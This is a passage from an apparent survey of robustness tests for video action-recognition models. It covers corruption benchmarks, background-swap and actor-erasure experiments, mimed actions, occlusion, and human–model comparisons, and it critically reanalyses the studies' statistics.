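The test used motion blur, snow, pixelation, impulse noise, brightness and elastic transform, which stretches and squeezes small regions of the picture. The settings came from ImageNet-C severity levels 1, 3 and 5. On 500 SSv2 clips, V-JEPA 2.1 was the most accurate at every level, followed by V-JEPA 2, VideoMAEv2 and VideoPrism. At level 5, V-JEPA 2.1 also kept the largest share of its accuracy on five of the six corruptions.

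A sample of 500 clips across 174 classes averages fewer than three clips per class and has a margin of error of about ±4 points. That is precise enough to separate V-JEPA 2.1 from VideoMAEv2, which are 20 points apart on clean videos, but not the newer V-JEPA models, which are two points apart.

Alrasheed and colleagues repeated the test on 1,653 kitchen clips from EGTEA Gaze+, with 106 actions. The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming the six corruptions have equal weight.

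| EGTEA Gaze+ | Clean accuracy | Relative robustness, all six | Without elastic | Elastic alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 79.2% | .872 | .972 | .37 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 74.7% | .857 | .939 | .45 |
| V-JEPA 1 | 64.3% | .874 | .931 | .59 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 54.0% | .810 | .902 | .35 |
| VideoPrism | 34.1% | .663 | .704 | .46 |

Elastic transform changes the ranking. Alrasheed and colleagues report the average without it, partly because relative robustness is a ratio and the strongest encoders have the most accuracy to lose. But the ratio can't fully explain the change in ranking, because the newest model, V-JEPA 2.1, also has the lowest absolute accuracy under elastic transform. Multiplying relative robustness by clean accuracy gives about 38 per cent correct for V-JEPA 1, 33 for V-JEPA 2 and 30 for V-JEPA 2.1.

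Every model loses between 8 and 12 points of accuracy when averaged over all six corruptions, and VideoPrism's low ratio comes mostly from its low starting accuracy. Without elastic transform, V-JEPA 2.1 loses about 2 points and VideoPrism about 10. V-JEPA 2.1 therefore has the advantage on the other five corruptions (blur, snow, pixelation, noise and brightness) in both points lost and ratios.

### Results when part of the video is missing

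Three further tests removed information. The first moved a grey square, up to half as wide as the frame's shorter side, across the picture. The second replaced up to 62.5 per cent of the frames with the last visible one. The third, patch dropout, blanked up to half of the blocks that make up the video, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long.

| EGTEA Gaze+, relative robustness | Moving square | Frozen frames | Patch dropout |
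|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | .969 | .886 | .859 |
| V-JEPA 2 | .936 | .879 | .712 |
| V-JEPA 1 | .905 | .849 | .567 |
| VideoMAEv2 | .922 | .817 | .540 |
| VideoPrism | .807 | .840 | .300 |

Of these corruptions, frozen frames most closely resemble a common fault, a stalled stream, and the models differ by only .07 on them. The models differ by .56 on patch dropout, but few cameras fail by blanking out scattered squares of the image.

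Alrasheed and colleagues also used the frozen encoders to control a simulated robot arm that opened drawers and closed doors. With V-JEPA 2.1, the arm succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts on clean video but only 46 per cent under severe impulse noise, severe snow or patch dropout. With V-JEPA 2, success fell from 97 to 22 per cent. By comparison, V-JEPA 2.1 keeps about 79 per cent of its labelling accuracy on EGTEA at severity level 5. The tasks and corruptions differ, so the comparison is rough, but a model that can still label actions in corrupted video may not be good enough to control a robot.

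### Stable features can be useless

Alrasheed and colleagues also used cosine similarity to compare each encoder's features for clean and corrupted videos. With half the blocks blanked on SSv2, VideoPrism's similarity stayed above .98, but its accuracy fell to 2.7 per cent, from only 20.6 per cent on a similar set of clean clips. V-JEPA 2.1's features changed more, yet it still labelled 46.1 per cent of the videos correctly. On EGTEA, VideoPrism's accuracy fell from 34.1 to 4.2 per cent, with a similarity of .976.

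A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose each video's features are just two numbers. The first is large and the same for every video, and the second separates opening from closing. Opening is (10, 1) and closing is (10, −1). Their similarity is

(10 × 10 − 1 × 1) / (10² + 1²) = 99 / 101 = .98

A corruption that turned every "opening" into a "closing" would leave the similarity at .98 and make every answer wrong.

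VideoPrism's features may have a large shared component of this kind, because their similarity to the clean features stays high even when noise replaces the whole video. Alrasheed and colleagues also standardised the features, which removes whatever all videos have in common, and then labelled each clip by its nearest neighbours among the clean clips. Under severe patch dropout, only 7.2 per cent of VideoPrism's clips kept the label they had when clean, which is also consistent with a large shared component. Alrasheed and colleagues themselves attribute the result to contrastive learning compressing the differences between similar actions, but they don't test that separately.

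An operator who checks for camera faults by comparing features could therefore see almost no change even as the predicted labels become useless. Feature similarity is easier to interpret alongside a baseline, such as the similarity between two unrelated clips.

### Is the pretraining objective the cause?

Most of V-JEPA 2.1's lead over VideoMAEv2 under occlusion must come from something that changed between versions of V-JEPA. Both models learn from videos with hidden patches, and Alrasheed and colleagues take the gap between them as direct evidence that predicting features instead of pixels matters most. But V-JEPA 1 also predicts features, and averaged over their three occlusion tests, it is only .015 ahead of VideoMAEv2 and .131 behind V-JEPA 2.1. It keeps .567 of its accuracy under patch dropout, compared with .540 for VideoMAEv2, and keeps less than VideoMAEv2 under the moving square.

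Resolution is one possible explanation. V-JEPA 2.1 divides each frame into 576 patches and V-JEPA 2 into 256. If the blanked blocks are 16 pixels wide at every resolution, each covers less of the scene in a larger frame, so more of each object stays recognisable. Clip length also differs, at 16 frames for V-JEPA 1 and 64 for V-JEPA 2.

The study's results make it unlikely that the amount of training data explains V-JEPA's resistance to blur and noise, though it could partly explain V-JEPA 2's higher score under patch dropout. V-JEPA 2 was trained on eleven times as many clips as V-JEPA 1. Its clean accuracy was 9 points higher on the full EGTEA test set but barely higher on SSv2, and its relative robustness to corruption was nearly the same. VideoPrism had the largest training set and did worst.

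A harder problem is that the V-JEPA models were pretrained on SSv2 videos, though without the labels. SSv2 makes up 8.4 per cent of V-JEPA 1's training clips and 0.76 per cent of V-JEPA 2's, about 168,000 clips in each case. Without the same figures for VideoMAEv2 and VideoPrism, nobody can tell how much of an advantage this was. EGTEA removes part of the concern because its first-person kitchen footage looks quite different, but it still bears some resemblance to V-JEPA 1's training data, which includes instructional videos.

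On EGTEA, the five models also rank in the same order by relative robustness without elastic transform as by clean accuracy. If a model scores "opening" only slightly above "closing" on a clean clip, a small disturbance can switch its prediction, so weak classifiers may be fragile whatever their pretraining. One test would be to train V-JEPA's probe on fewer labelled clips until its clean accuracy dropped to VideoMAEv2's 54 per cent, and then compare the two models under corruption.

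Alrasheed and colleagues also compared frozen V-JEPA 2 with two models, TimeSformer and an earlier VideoMAE, whose weights were all trained on SSv2 labels. TimeSformer had the highest relative robustness in the 2021 study but lost accuracy fastest in this comparison. The VideoMAE model has a smaller network than V-JEPA 2 and takes 16 frames instead of 64. A frozen newer encoder can evidently beat older networks trained for the task, but these three models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the training objective.

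### When sound and picture fail together

A storm can degrade a video's sound as well as its images. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) corrupts both together, using 15 matched pairs of audio and visual corruptions at five severity levels. For example, "rain" draws drops on the frames and adds the sound of heavy rain, while "interference" rotates the frames and cuts out the sound at random. The benchmark has four test sets, including Kinetics-2C, with 3,111 clips in 32 classes, and VGGSound-2C, with 14,046 clips in 309 classes.

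| Severity level 5 | Kinetics-2C: clean | Corrupted | Relative | VGGSound-2C: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAVM | 78.1% | 48.1% | .62 | .42 |
| CAV-MAE | 88.1% | 58.2% | .66 | .54 |
| EquiAV | 86.0% | 63.7% | .74 | .55 |
| AudioCLIP | 51.0% | 23.6% | .46 | .41 |
| ImageBind | 52.5% | 26.8% | .51 | .36 |
| Wav2CLIP | 52.7% | 17.3% | .33 | .21 |

The first three models were trained on each dataset's labels. The last three were not, and instead choose the class whose name best matches the audio and video. These three keep the smallest share of their accuracy under corruption, but their clean accuracy is also far lower. As with VideoPrism, it is therefore hard to separate the effect of contrastive learning from that of weak clean performance.

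Maharana and colleagues also corrupted one signal at a time for CAV-MAE. On Kinetics-2C, accuracy fell by 12.6 points when they corrupted only the video, 7.1 when they corrupted only the audio, and 30.0 when they corrupted both, about 10 more than the sum of the separate drops. On VGGSound-2C, the drops were 9.5, 15.0 and 30.0 points, respectively. The model can rely on one signal when only the other is corrupted. Testing with corrupted video and clean audio therefore overstates how well an audio-visual system will cope with a storm or a noisy crowd.

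Four of the six models, including CAV-MAE, receive a single video frame, so these results are weak evidence of how well models recognise motion in corrupted video. Two other models, TBN and TIM, follow events over time, and Maharana and colleagues tested them on 205 long kitchen recordings. Under corruption, TIM kept 86 per cent of its accuracy for verbs and 73 per cent for nouns, while TBN kept 79 and 54 per cent. If a few verbs, such as taking and putting, make up much of the data, guessing them could partly explain why both models held up better on verbs.

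### Answering questions about degraded video

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested video-language models on multiple-choice questions about driving and daily-life videos. It applied 12 corruptions to the videos and asked the same 32,523 questions about the clean and corrupted versions. The questions come in three levels, from noticing an obvious object or event to combining several observations. All 23 open models were less accurate on the corrupted videos, by 7.8 to 11.4 points overall.

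| Corruption | Clean (mean of 23 models) | Corrupted | Points lost, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass occlusion | 80.8% | 60.6% | 15.3–24.2 |
| Defocus | 81.6% | 67.5% | 10.8–19.4 |
| Low bit rate | 80.6% | 69.6% | 8.0–14.7 |
| Wet lens | 82.1% | 71.5% | 7.7–12.7 |
| Underexposure | 80.7% | 71.1% | 6.5–14.8 |
| Snow | 70.9% | 61.4% | 6.4–11.9 |
| Rain | 72.0% | 63.2% | 6.1–12.0 |
| Fog | 72.3% | 63.6% | 5.0–12.6 |
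| Motion blur | 80.6% | 73.5% | 4.5–9.9 |
| Night | 72.1% | 65.7% | 4.5–9.4 |
| Overexposure | 81.6% | 75.9% | 4.3–7.0 |
| Bit error | 80.7% | 76.4% | 2.9–6.4 |

Glass occlusion, a mixture of translucent smears, blur and tint, was the worst corruption for every model. This ranking depends on the test settings, because each corruption had one fixed strength. Rain, snow, night and fog also appeared only on driving videos, while the other eight corruptions appeared only on scenes from daily life.

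These numbers are not comparable with accuracy on Kinetics or SSv2. With four options, a model that sees nothing still gets about 25 per cent, against a quarter of one per cent for a guess among 400 actions. Under glass occlusion the average model keeps 75 per cent of its accuracy, but only 64 per cent of the part above guessing:

(60.6 − 25) / (80.8 − 25) = .64

The question also gives the model a hint about what to look for, which an action recognition model doesn't get. For example, "Did the pedestrian stop?" mentions a pedestrian. But a question can depend on a small detail that a smear on the glass hides, while the action remains obvious from the rest of the scene.

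Glass occlusion lowered accuracy by 27.1 points on the easiest questions and 14.0 on the hardest. He et al. caution that accuracy on hard questions has less room to fall because it is already lower on clean video. That room is smaller still because guessing alone would score 25 per cent.

GRAPE-Bench tests five sizes of one model, Qwen3.5, so it isolates the effect of size better than the 2021 and 2023 studies did. From 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, accuracy on corrupted videos rises from 56.0 to 80.3 per cent and relative robustness from .84 to .91. The improvement is uneven, since the 2-billion version loses more points to corruption than the smallest one.

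He and colleagues also wrote 1,716 questions about 572 driving videos recorded mostly in real rain, snow, fog or darkness. Some rankings from the artificial conditions reversed on these videos. MiniCPM-V 4.5 beats the 8-billion-parameter Cosmos-Reason2 under all four artificial driving conditions, with 64.3 against 60.8 per cent in rain, but in real rain it scores 67.9 against 74.2. The artificial weather may not have caused the reversal. Adding the published losses back to the scores shows that MiniCPM-V 4.5 already leads by about 1 to 3 points on the clean versions of the artificially corrupted videos. The two sets also use different scenes and questions, which alone could reverse the order. He and colleagues likewise describe the reversal as a broader distribution shift.

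### Are the standard corruptions still unfamiliar?

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests web-trained image models on unfamiliar corruptions, because the models' training images already include blur, noise, snow and compression. A high score may then come from training on those corruptions rather than from an ability to handle new ones.

LAION-C was built to replace ImageNet-C. It has more than 130,000 images in 16 broad classes and uses six deliberately strange distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or changing its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Three findings suggest that these distortions are less familiar to models than those in ImageNet-C. Pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions were easy to find in LAION, a huge collection of web images. Models' scores clustered near the top on a 16-class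 version of ImageNet-C but varied widely on LAION-C. LAION-C is also farther from LAION on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, at about 70 compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

The search convincingly shows that such images exist, but not how common they are. The difficulty of LAION-C is weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues set the strongest distortion level so that either people or a standard image transformer did no better than chance. The distance measure would also rise for any drastic distortion, familiar or not. However, the best models matched or beat the best human observers on the new distortions. This counts against a purely sceptical reading, because exposure to ordinary blur can't easily explain it.

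The same doubt applies to video. V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 were trained on more than a million hours of internet footage, which must include plenty of shaky, dark and heavily compressed clips. Maharana and colleagues suspect that performance drops less on AudioSet partly because its two million unfiltered YouTube clips expose models to natural noise. The evidence is weak, because AudioSet uses a more forgiving metric and CAV-MAE's relative robustness there, .64, is no higher than its .66 on Kinetics-2C.

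Elastic transform is probably the least familiar of the six corruptions in the V-JEPA study, as few web videos have a rippling picture. V-JEPA 2.1's advantage over VideoMAEv2 on EGTEA is .07 on the other five corruptions and about .02 on elastic transform. The familiarity argument predicts this smaller gap, but elastic transform is also so destructive that it leaves little accuracy to compare. V-JEPA 2.1 is far ahead on blanked blocks, even though they are also rare in web videos.

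A model pretrained on web-scale video may perform well in the dark because its training data included dark clips. That possibility matters when predicting how the model will handle faults its training videos lacked, such as an unusual sensor defect or the artefacts of a new codec, but not when choosing a model for a dim corridor. To measure the effect of exposure during training, researchers could train the same encoder twice, once after filtering out clips with a particular corruption, and compare the two versions on that corruption.

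## Experiments that hide or replace parts of the scene, with human viewers for comparison

Accuracy on noisy or blurred clips can show that a model fails, but it seldom shows which part of the picture the model relied on. Changing one part of the scene and leaving the rest alone gives better evidence. If a model still answers "swimming" after an editor has erased the swimmer, its answer must come from the pool. Researchers have erased actors, covered them with other objects, put them in front of new backgrounds, and collected videos of people miming without props. Several groups also tested human viewers, though people and models rarely had the same task.

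### Actors on new backgrounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, built two tests from Kinetics-400, UCF101 and HMDB51. For SCUBA, they cut the actor out of every frame and pasted the cut-outs onto one still image. Frame t of the new clip is

x̂(t) = m(t) × x(t) + (1 − m(t)) × b

where x(t) is the original frame, b is the new background, and the mask m(t) is 1 at pixels that belong to the actor and 0 elsewhere. The backgrounds are photographs of places, computer-generated paintings or wavy stripes. For SCUFO, they picked one frame from each SCUBA clip and repeated it, which removes the movement as well. The model then has only the actor's pose, clothes and equipment to go on.

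| Kinetics-400 (per cent) | Original | New background | New background, frozen | Correct answers that survive freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSM | 71.1 | 37.4 | 17.2 | 39 |
| SlowFast | 65.6 | 35.8 | 20.8 | 47 |
| Swin-T | 74.0 | 41.7 | 18.2 | 38 |
| VideoMAE | 80.0 | 52.5 | 24.7 | 43 |
| X-CLIP | 84.1 | 56.1 | 33.5 | 55 |

Each score is an average over the three kinds of background, and the last column is calculated from these scores. Swin-T is a small video transformer, and X-CLIP extends a model trained on web images and text.

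All five models lose 28 to 34 percentage points of accuracy when the background changes. VideoMAE and X-CLIP keep about two thirds of their accuracy, and the other three keep a little over half. More than half of X-CLIP's correct answers on new backgrounds stay correct when the actor freezes. For 25.3 per cent of the clips, X-CLIP recognises the action only when the actor moves. This is slightly less than Swin-T's 25.9 per cent, even though X-CLIP is 10 points more accurate on the original videos. X-CLIP's lead therefore comes from recognising actors' appearance better rather than their movement.

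Li and colleagues treat accuracy on frozen clips as a bias, which is too strict for some actions, because a still picture of someone halfway through a push-up is good evidence of push-ups. They also inserted a motionless actor from another video into clips, so that the still evidence was wrong. On striped backgrounds, this lowered TSM's accuracy from 34.3 to 20.2 per cent and Swin-T's from 44.8 to 25.3. Some of that loss may instead occur because the inserted actor can cover the moving one.

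The drop is largest on UCF101, where TSM's score falls from 94.6 to 25.6 per cent with Kinetics pretraining and from 84.8 to 10.7 per cent without it. This is surprising because the UCF101 masks are rectangles, which leave some of the original scene around the actor. UCF101 scenes may reveal the action more often, or the pasted rectangles may interfere with recognition. The comparison is also inexact, because only 910 test videos from 24 classes had masks, while the scores on original videos cover all 101 classes.

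To check that the editing had not destroyed the actions, Li and colleagues showed online workers each clip with a label and asked whether the moving parts showed that action. At least two of three workers said yes for 85 per cent of the clips from Kinetics, 86 per cent from HMDB51 and 96 per cent from UCF101. The researchers also mixed in wrong labels to catch workers who agreed with everything. Confirming a suggested label is much easier than choosing one of 400, so a model should not be expected to match the workers' 85 per cent on Kinetics.

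### Clips without the actor

Chung, Wu and Russakovsky (2022), in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, went further and erased the actor. Their toolkit, HAT, works in four steps:

1. A segmentation network marks the people in every frame.
2. An inpainting network fills the marked area with plausible background, giving a background-only clip.
3. For a human-only clip, the toolkit keeps the people and paints everything else in the average colour of the whole dataset. The average colour of the video itself could give away a green pitch or blue water.
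4. For an action-swap clip, it pastes the person from one video onto the emptied background of another.

They ran 74 publicly available Kinetics-400 models on the results. The table shows seven of them.

| Per cent | Original | Actor erased | Background from same class | Random class: actor's label | Random class: background's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSN | 71.8 | 49.0 | 60.2 | 13.3 | 28.1 |
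| TSM | 74.1 | 52.3 | 66.6 | 17.2 | 33.7 |
| I3D | 73.6 | 52.3 | 64.9 | 17.0 | 29.9 |
| X3D-M | 75.6 | 52.5 | 64.3 | 15.6 | 27.3 |
| SlowFast-101 | 78.1 | 56.1 | 69.6 | 18.2 | 33.6 |
| TimeSformer | 78.0 | 53.9 | 65.3 | 15.6 | 28.8 |
| CSN-152 | 82.4 | 59.0 | 72.9 | 25.2 | 32.2 |

TSN averages over frames without modelling their order, and CSN-152 is a 3D convolutional network pretrained on a much larger video collection.

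The models keep about 70 per cent of their accuracy when the actor is erased. If a model still answers "swimming" after the swimmer is erased, the answer matches the original label but no longer describes the clip. The model can only have reached it through a shortcut, a feature that went with the label in the training videos but is not the action itself. In use, such a model might report swimming when the camera is pointed at an empty pool.

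Chung and colleagues conclude that about 70 per cent of the accuracy comes from regions outside the person. The experiment doesn't support that figure, because the two kinds of evidence overlap. A model may recognise the same swimming video from either the pool or the stroke, and erasing the swimmer leaves the pool. The model also has to choose some action, so even one that normally relies on the stroke might use the pool when there is no swimmer. HAT also counts anything the person handles as background, so a guitar stays in the picture after the guitarist is erased. The shortcut can therefore be an object as well as a place.

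Swapped backgrounds are a better test of whether a model relies more on the person or the background, because the two suggest different answers. Averaged over the 74 models, the answer matched the person in 16.8 per cent of clips and the background in 29.5 per cent. More than half matched neither. Accuracy on people against plain grey was about 20 per cent, not much higher than on swapped backgrounds. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from losing the original background, and the conflicting one adds little.

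How much accuracy drops when the background is replaced depends heavily on what the mask keeps and where the new background comes from. TSM correctly identifies the actor's action in 37 per cent of SCUBA clips but only 17 per cent of HAT's random swaps. SCUBA's masks for Kinetics keep the most prominent object as well as the person, so a guitarist often keeps the guitar. HAT takes its backgrounds from videos of other Kinetics actions, which may contain objects that suggest another of the model's labels.

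TimeSformer was the most robust model in the 2021 corruption study, but here it recognises the person in 15.6 per cent of random swaps, below I3D and TSM. A model can cope well with fog and noise because it has learned to use the whole scene, which doesn't help when the scene is misleading.

Pretraining on more video helps only partly. For one version of CSN-152, it raised accuracy on the person's action from 19.5 to 25.3 per cent, but answers that matched the background also rose, from 30.8 to 32.1 per cent. Chung and colleagues also suggest that training on fewer frames increases reliance on the background. The evidence for this is slight, since TSN models trained on 3, 5 and 8 frames keep similar shares of their accuracy without the actor (.694, .683 and .679).

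### How much damage does the editing do?

A cut-out person with ragged edges is unfamiliar to a model, so editing could lower accuracy whatever the background. As a partial control, HAT includes clips whose new background comes from another video of the same class. The seven models in the table lose 8 to 13 points on these clips, compared with 57 to 62 when the background comes from a random class. This suggests that pasting alone does little harm, but a model that used only the background could also do well on same-class clips, so the control can't rule out that editing makes the person hard to recognize.

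Erasing people can cause the opposite error, making models look more dependent on the background than they are, because traces of the people may remain. A manual check of HAT's output in *Learning Human Action Recognition Representations Without Real Humans* (2023) found that the toolkit misses people in crowds and people who appear very small. In one basketball video, players were still moving after the removal step, and in other videos the outline of a person remained. *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks* (2025) hides the outline by combining the body masks from all frames, enlarging the result by a factor of 1.2, and filling that same area throughout the video, so that its shape no longer follows the body.

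### Mimed actions

Miming separates an action from its usual surroundings without any video editing. Weinzaepfel and Rogez's *Mimetics* (2019) is a set of 713 YouTube clips of people miming 50 Kinetics actions, such as brushing teeth or playing the violin. It is only for testing models trained on real examples. Weinzaepfel and Rogez had to watch hours of video to find the clips because the usual method, narrowing the search with an image classifier, fails on mimed actions.

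Among the models that Chung and colleagues tested, those that did better on Mimetics also recognised more actions in front of swapped backgrounds. Mimetics clips have no pasted edges, so this agreement is good evidence that bad editing does not fully explain the swap results. The dataset has 713 clips, which gives a score of 20 per cent a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to compare models, but an average of 14 clips per class is too few to show which actions are hardest. The dataset also includes only clips that a human observer could recognise, so human success on it does not show how well people recognise mimed actions in general.

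*Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (2025) raises two objections to testing newer models on Mimetics. The clips contain varying amounts of helpful context that an experimenter can't adjust, and because they are on YouTube, they may be in the training data of web-trained models. The paper introduces MIME, a test in which the experimenter can change the context around a mimed action.

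The background can be useful evidence of an action, as a kitchen is of cooking, even though results on mimes can make any use of it look like a mistake. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025), models that received only the segmented person did better on Mimetics and on swapped backgrounds, but their accuracy on ordinary videos of 50 Kinetics classes dropped sharply. Whether a model should ignore the scene depends on where the camera will be. In an operating theatre, for example, the background is the same for every action, so it can't help to tell one action from another.

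### Actors behind other objects

Furniture, vehicles and other people often hide part of an action. *On Occlusions in Video Action Detection* (2024) introduces five test sets for action detection, in which a model must locate the actor as well as name the action. O-UCF and O-JHMDB contain artificial occluders, some fixed and some moving. OVIS-UCF and OVIS-JHMDB use occluders with realistic motion, and Real-OUCF contains real-world scenes with occlusion.

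Transformers did better than convolutional networks on these tests, even when the convolutional networks had been trained on occluded videos. The paper's training recipes beat existing detectors by 32.3 per cent on O-UCF and 32.7 per cent on O-JHMDB, but by only 2.6 per cent on Real-OUCF. Large gains on artificial occluders are therefore a poor guide to gains in real scenes. The same caution applies to patch dropout on frozen encoders, because the missing squares look nothing like real objects passing in front of the action. A detection score can also fall because the model draws its box in the wrong place, so these results do not show how often the model would still have classified the action correctly.

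### People and models on the same clips

Maharana and colleagues tested whether people could still recognise actions when both sound and picture were badly corrupted. Participants identified about 89 per cent of 30 difficult clips, hand-picked from VGGSound-2C and all at severity level 5. They found the digital corruptions slightly harder than the rest, and relied on sound in some clips and on the picture in others.

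At the same severity, CAV-MAE gets roughly 35 per cent of VGGSound-2C right, going by its published losses. The gap is large, but the two numbers come from different tests. CAV-MAE had to choose among 309 classes, which is harder than picking from a short list. With only thirty clips, the human score also has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, before counting differences between viewers. The test shows that people could still recognise these clips under severe corruption, but it gives only a rough idea of how far behind the models are.

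*Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, using first-person kitchen videos and answers from 4,360 people (the abstract says over 3,000). The researchers began with 36 videos, averaging 2.35 seconds, from a collection the same group introduced in *Human vs. Machine Minds* (2025). Half of the 36 were easy for an action recognition model and half were hard.

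They cut each video into four corner crops, then cut every crop that at least half of viewers recognised into four again, for up to seven rounds. When viewers recognised a crop but none of the four smaller ones inside it, the search stopped. This gave 474 smallest recognisable crops. (The published table implies 675, but it seems to double the number for the hard videos, since each crop should have four smaller ones and the table lists 804.)

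People and the model had different tasks. Viewers named the action and the object in up to three typed words, without a list to choose from, and software judged whether the meaning was close enough. The model, Side4Video, chose from a fixed list of verbs after training on 67,179 clips from the same kitchen dataset. Human accuracy is the share of viewers who were right, while the model's score is its confidence in the correct verb, so a score of .40 does not mean that the model is right 40 per cent of the time.

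Human recognition fell by 31 to 43 points, depending on the verb, between the smallest recognisable crops and the smaller crops taken from them. The model's confidence fell by at most 19 points, and it rose slightly for "close" and "put". The paper describes the model's changes as predominantly improvements, but confidence rose for only those two of the 14 verbs. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues conclude that people depend on a few decisive details, such as a hand on an object, while the model draws on evidence spread across the scene.

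The sharp human drop is partly a result of the search. The search kept a crop only if at least half of viewers recognised it and fewer than half recognised each smaller one, so human recognition had to fall at that point. The model's confidence did not have to fall there, and it also had less room to fall. For "put", the researchers matched the model to human performance by counting any confidence above about .15 as recognition, and a confidence of .15 can't fall by 30 points. A fairer comparison would repeat the search using the model's recognition instead of people's, then test people on the crops it finds.

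Measurements of what remained visible give better support for their conclusion. When people stopped recognising an action, the visible share of the handled object had fallen by 24 percentage points on average. When the model went from right to wrong, it had fallen by 14 points, almost the same as when the model stayed right. In one video, the model still predicted "put" with only 3 per cent of the object and less than 1 per cent of the hand in view. Another crop of that video kept most of the object and hand but removed 96 per cent of the surrounding objects, and the prediction changed to "close". This matches the HAT results, although the researchers chose the example, and "put" could be a label the model predicts often.

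Cropping corrected 257 of the model's wrong answers and made 866 of its right answers wrong. The researchers can't say whether cropping would sometimes help people too, because they stopped testing smaller crops once viewers had failed.

They also cut each of the 474 smallest recognisable crops into five blocks of time and rearranged the blocks. Viewers then recognised 129 of the crops, and the model recognised 48. All 474 had been recognisable to people before the rearrangement, so people lost 73 per cent of them. The model's loss can't be calculated without its score on the same crops in their normal order, so these results don't show that people handle disturbed timing better.

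Some of the human loss may also be due to chance. If viewers saw all 8,151 clips in the collection, each clip received roughly 19 answers, so a recognition rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. Some crops that just passed the threshold would have missed it on a second showing, even with their frames in the normal order. Showing the unaltered crops to a second group of viewers would show how many.

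## Tests on footage recorded under different conditions

Pasting an actor onto a new background leaves cut edges that no camera produces. Unaltered footage avoids this, but many conditions change at once. *Adversarial Augmentation Training Makes Action Recognition Models More Robust* (Kim, Gowda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with videos of people drinking. Most HMDB51 videos come from films, and the actors are usually easy to see and steady in the frame. In the Kinetics videos, which come from YouTube, the camera may shake or lie on its side, the room may be dark, and someone else may be doing something different in the same shot. YouTube's compression also badly damages dark areas, so videos shot in dim rooms often have compression damage too.

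Researchers need real recordings to test models on unfamiliar places, people and camera positions. Software can darken and compress a clean video, but it can't provide a ceiling view of someone drinking or reproduce how people hold a cup in a place the training videos never covered. Like videos filmed in real rain, though, these recordings have no matching version filmed under ordinary conditions, so it is hard to say what caused an error.

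### Searching YouTube for unusual conditions

Schiappa and colleagues built UCF101-DS (DS stands for "distribution shift") from YouTube searches. Each search combined the name of a UCF101 action with up to two terms for a condition, such as "underwater" or "low light". Some searches also included words such as "prank" or "reaction". The researchers kept videos that were under 60 seconds long and at least 256 pixels high and wide, and checked by hand that each showed the right action. They then cut the videos into clips of under ten seconds. The dataset contains 4,708 clips from 536 source videos and covers 47 of the 101 UCF101 classes.

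The paper describes 63 shifts in 15 categories, but its table lists only 14 categories, which account for all 4,708 clips. The 63 shifts are search terms. They include "unusual" and the misspelling "unsual", "rain" and "in rain", and three versions of "slow motion", so the dataset covers fewer than 63 distinct conditions.

The third column below is an estimate that assumes every source video gave the average of 8.8 clips.

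| Category | Clips | Source videos (estimate) | Examples of search terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point of view | 992 | 113 | go pro, shaky, upside down |
| Outdoor scenery | 777 | 88 | desert, underwater, on the road |
| Lighting | 616 | 70 | at night, low light |
| Style | 535 | 61 | animation, vintage, text on screen |
| Actor | 420 | 48 | animal, costume, toy |
| Obscure | 378 | 43 | unusual |
| Weather | 287 | 33 | fog, rain, snow, muddy |
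| Speed | 251 | 29 | slow mo, fastest |
| Crowd | 176 | 20 | crowd |
| Indoor scenery | 96 | 11 | at the gym, in garage |
| Occluded | 59 | 7 | obstructed view |
| Ethnicity | 50 | 6 | african, asian |
| Age | 47 | 5 | kids, old person |
| Behavioural | 24 | 3 | prank, scary |

Schiappa and colleagues compared the transformer MViT with the convolutional network ResNet50. Both were pretrained on Kinetics-400 and then trained on unaltered UCF101 videos. MViT was usually more robust, but ResNet50 usually was when both were trained on corrupted videos instead. Of the models trained on unaltered videos, MViT did better on changes in scene, occlusion and ethnicity, while ResNet50 did better on changes in speed and age. They conclude that the models are generally not robust to natural shifts.

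The result for changes of scene is based on the most data, roughly 100 source videos. The results for occlusion, ethnicity and age are based on about five to seven videos each, so a single video could decide which model comes out ahead. The ethnicity category is far too small to show whether either model performs differently across groups of people. The category also includes videos of African and Asian people as departures from the normal UCF101 video, which reflects who appears in UCF101.

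Some of the outdoor clips may show typical settings for their actions. A search for "biking on the road" mostly returns ordinary biking, and people normally throw a javelin "outside". If many clips are like this, the category tests new footage of familiar conditions more than it tests new scenery.

On UCF101-P, MViT handled artificial noise far better than the convolutional networks did. Lighting would be a useful category for comparing that result with performance in real darkness, but Schiappa and colleagues do not mention it among the categories where MViT has the advantage. Their list may be incomplete, but an advantage as large as the one under artificial noise would have been worth reporting. Besides adding noise, real darkness hides the actor and removes colour, and a model that handles noise may not handle either of these.

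Pretraining on Kinetics-400 makes the test easier to an unknown degree, because both models may already have seen conditions that are absent from UCF101. Some source videos could also be in both collections, and Schiappa and colleagues do not report checking for this.

### How much evidence 4,708 clips provide

Clips from the same video share an actor, a place and a camera, so a model tends to get many of them wrong for the same reason. Schiappa and colleagues give results for two long videos:

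| Correct clips | MViT | ResNet50 | X3D | R3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High jump (31 clips) | 14 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Haircut (76 clips) | 32 | 18 | – | – |

These examples show that a model can give different answers for different clips from one video. X3D getting only 2 of 31 clips right also shows how strongly the results can depend on the source video. A model with an independent 60 per cent chance of being right on each clip would almost never score that low. Something about this video, perhaps the camera angle, must have affected nearly all the clips.

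A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent clips would give the same precision:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1) r]

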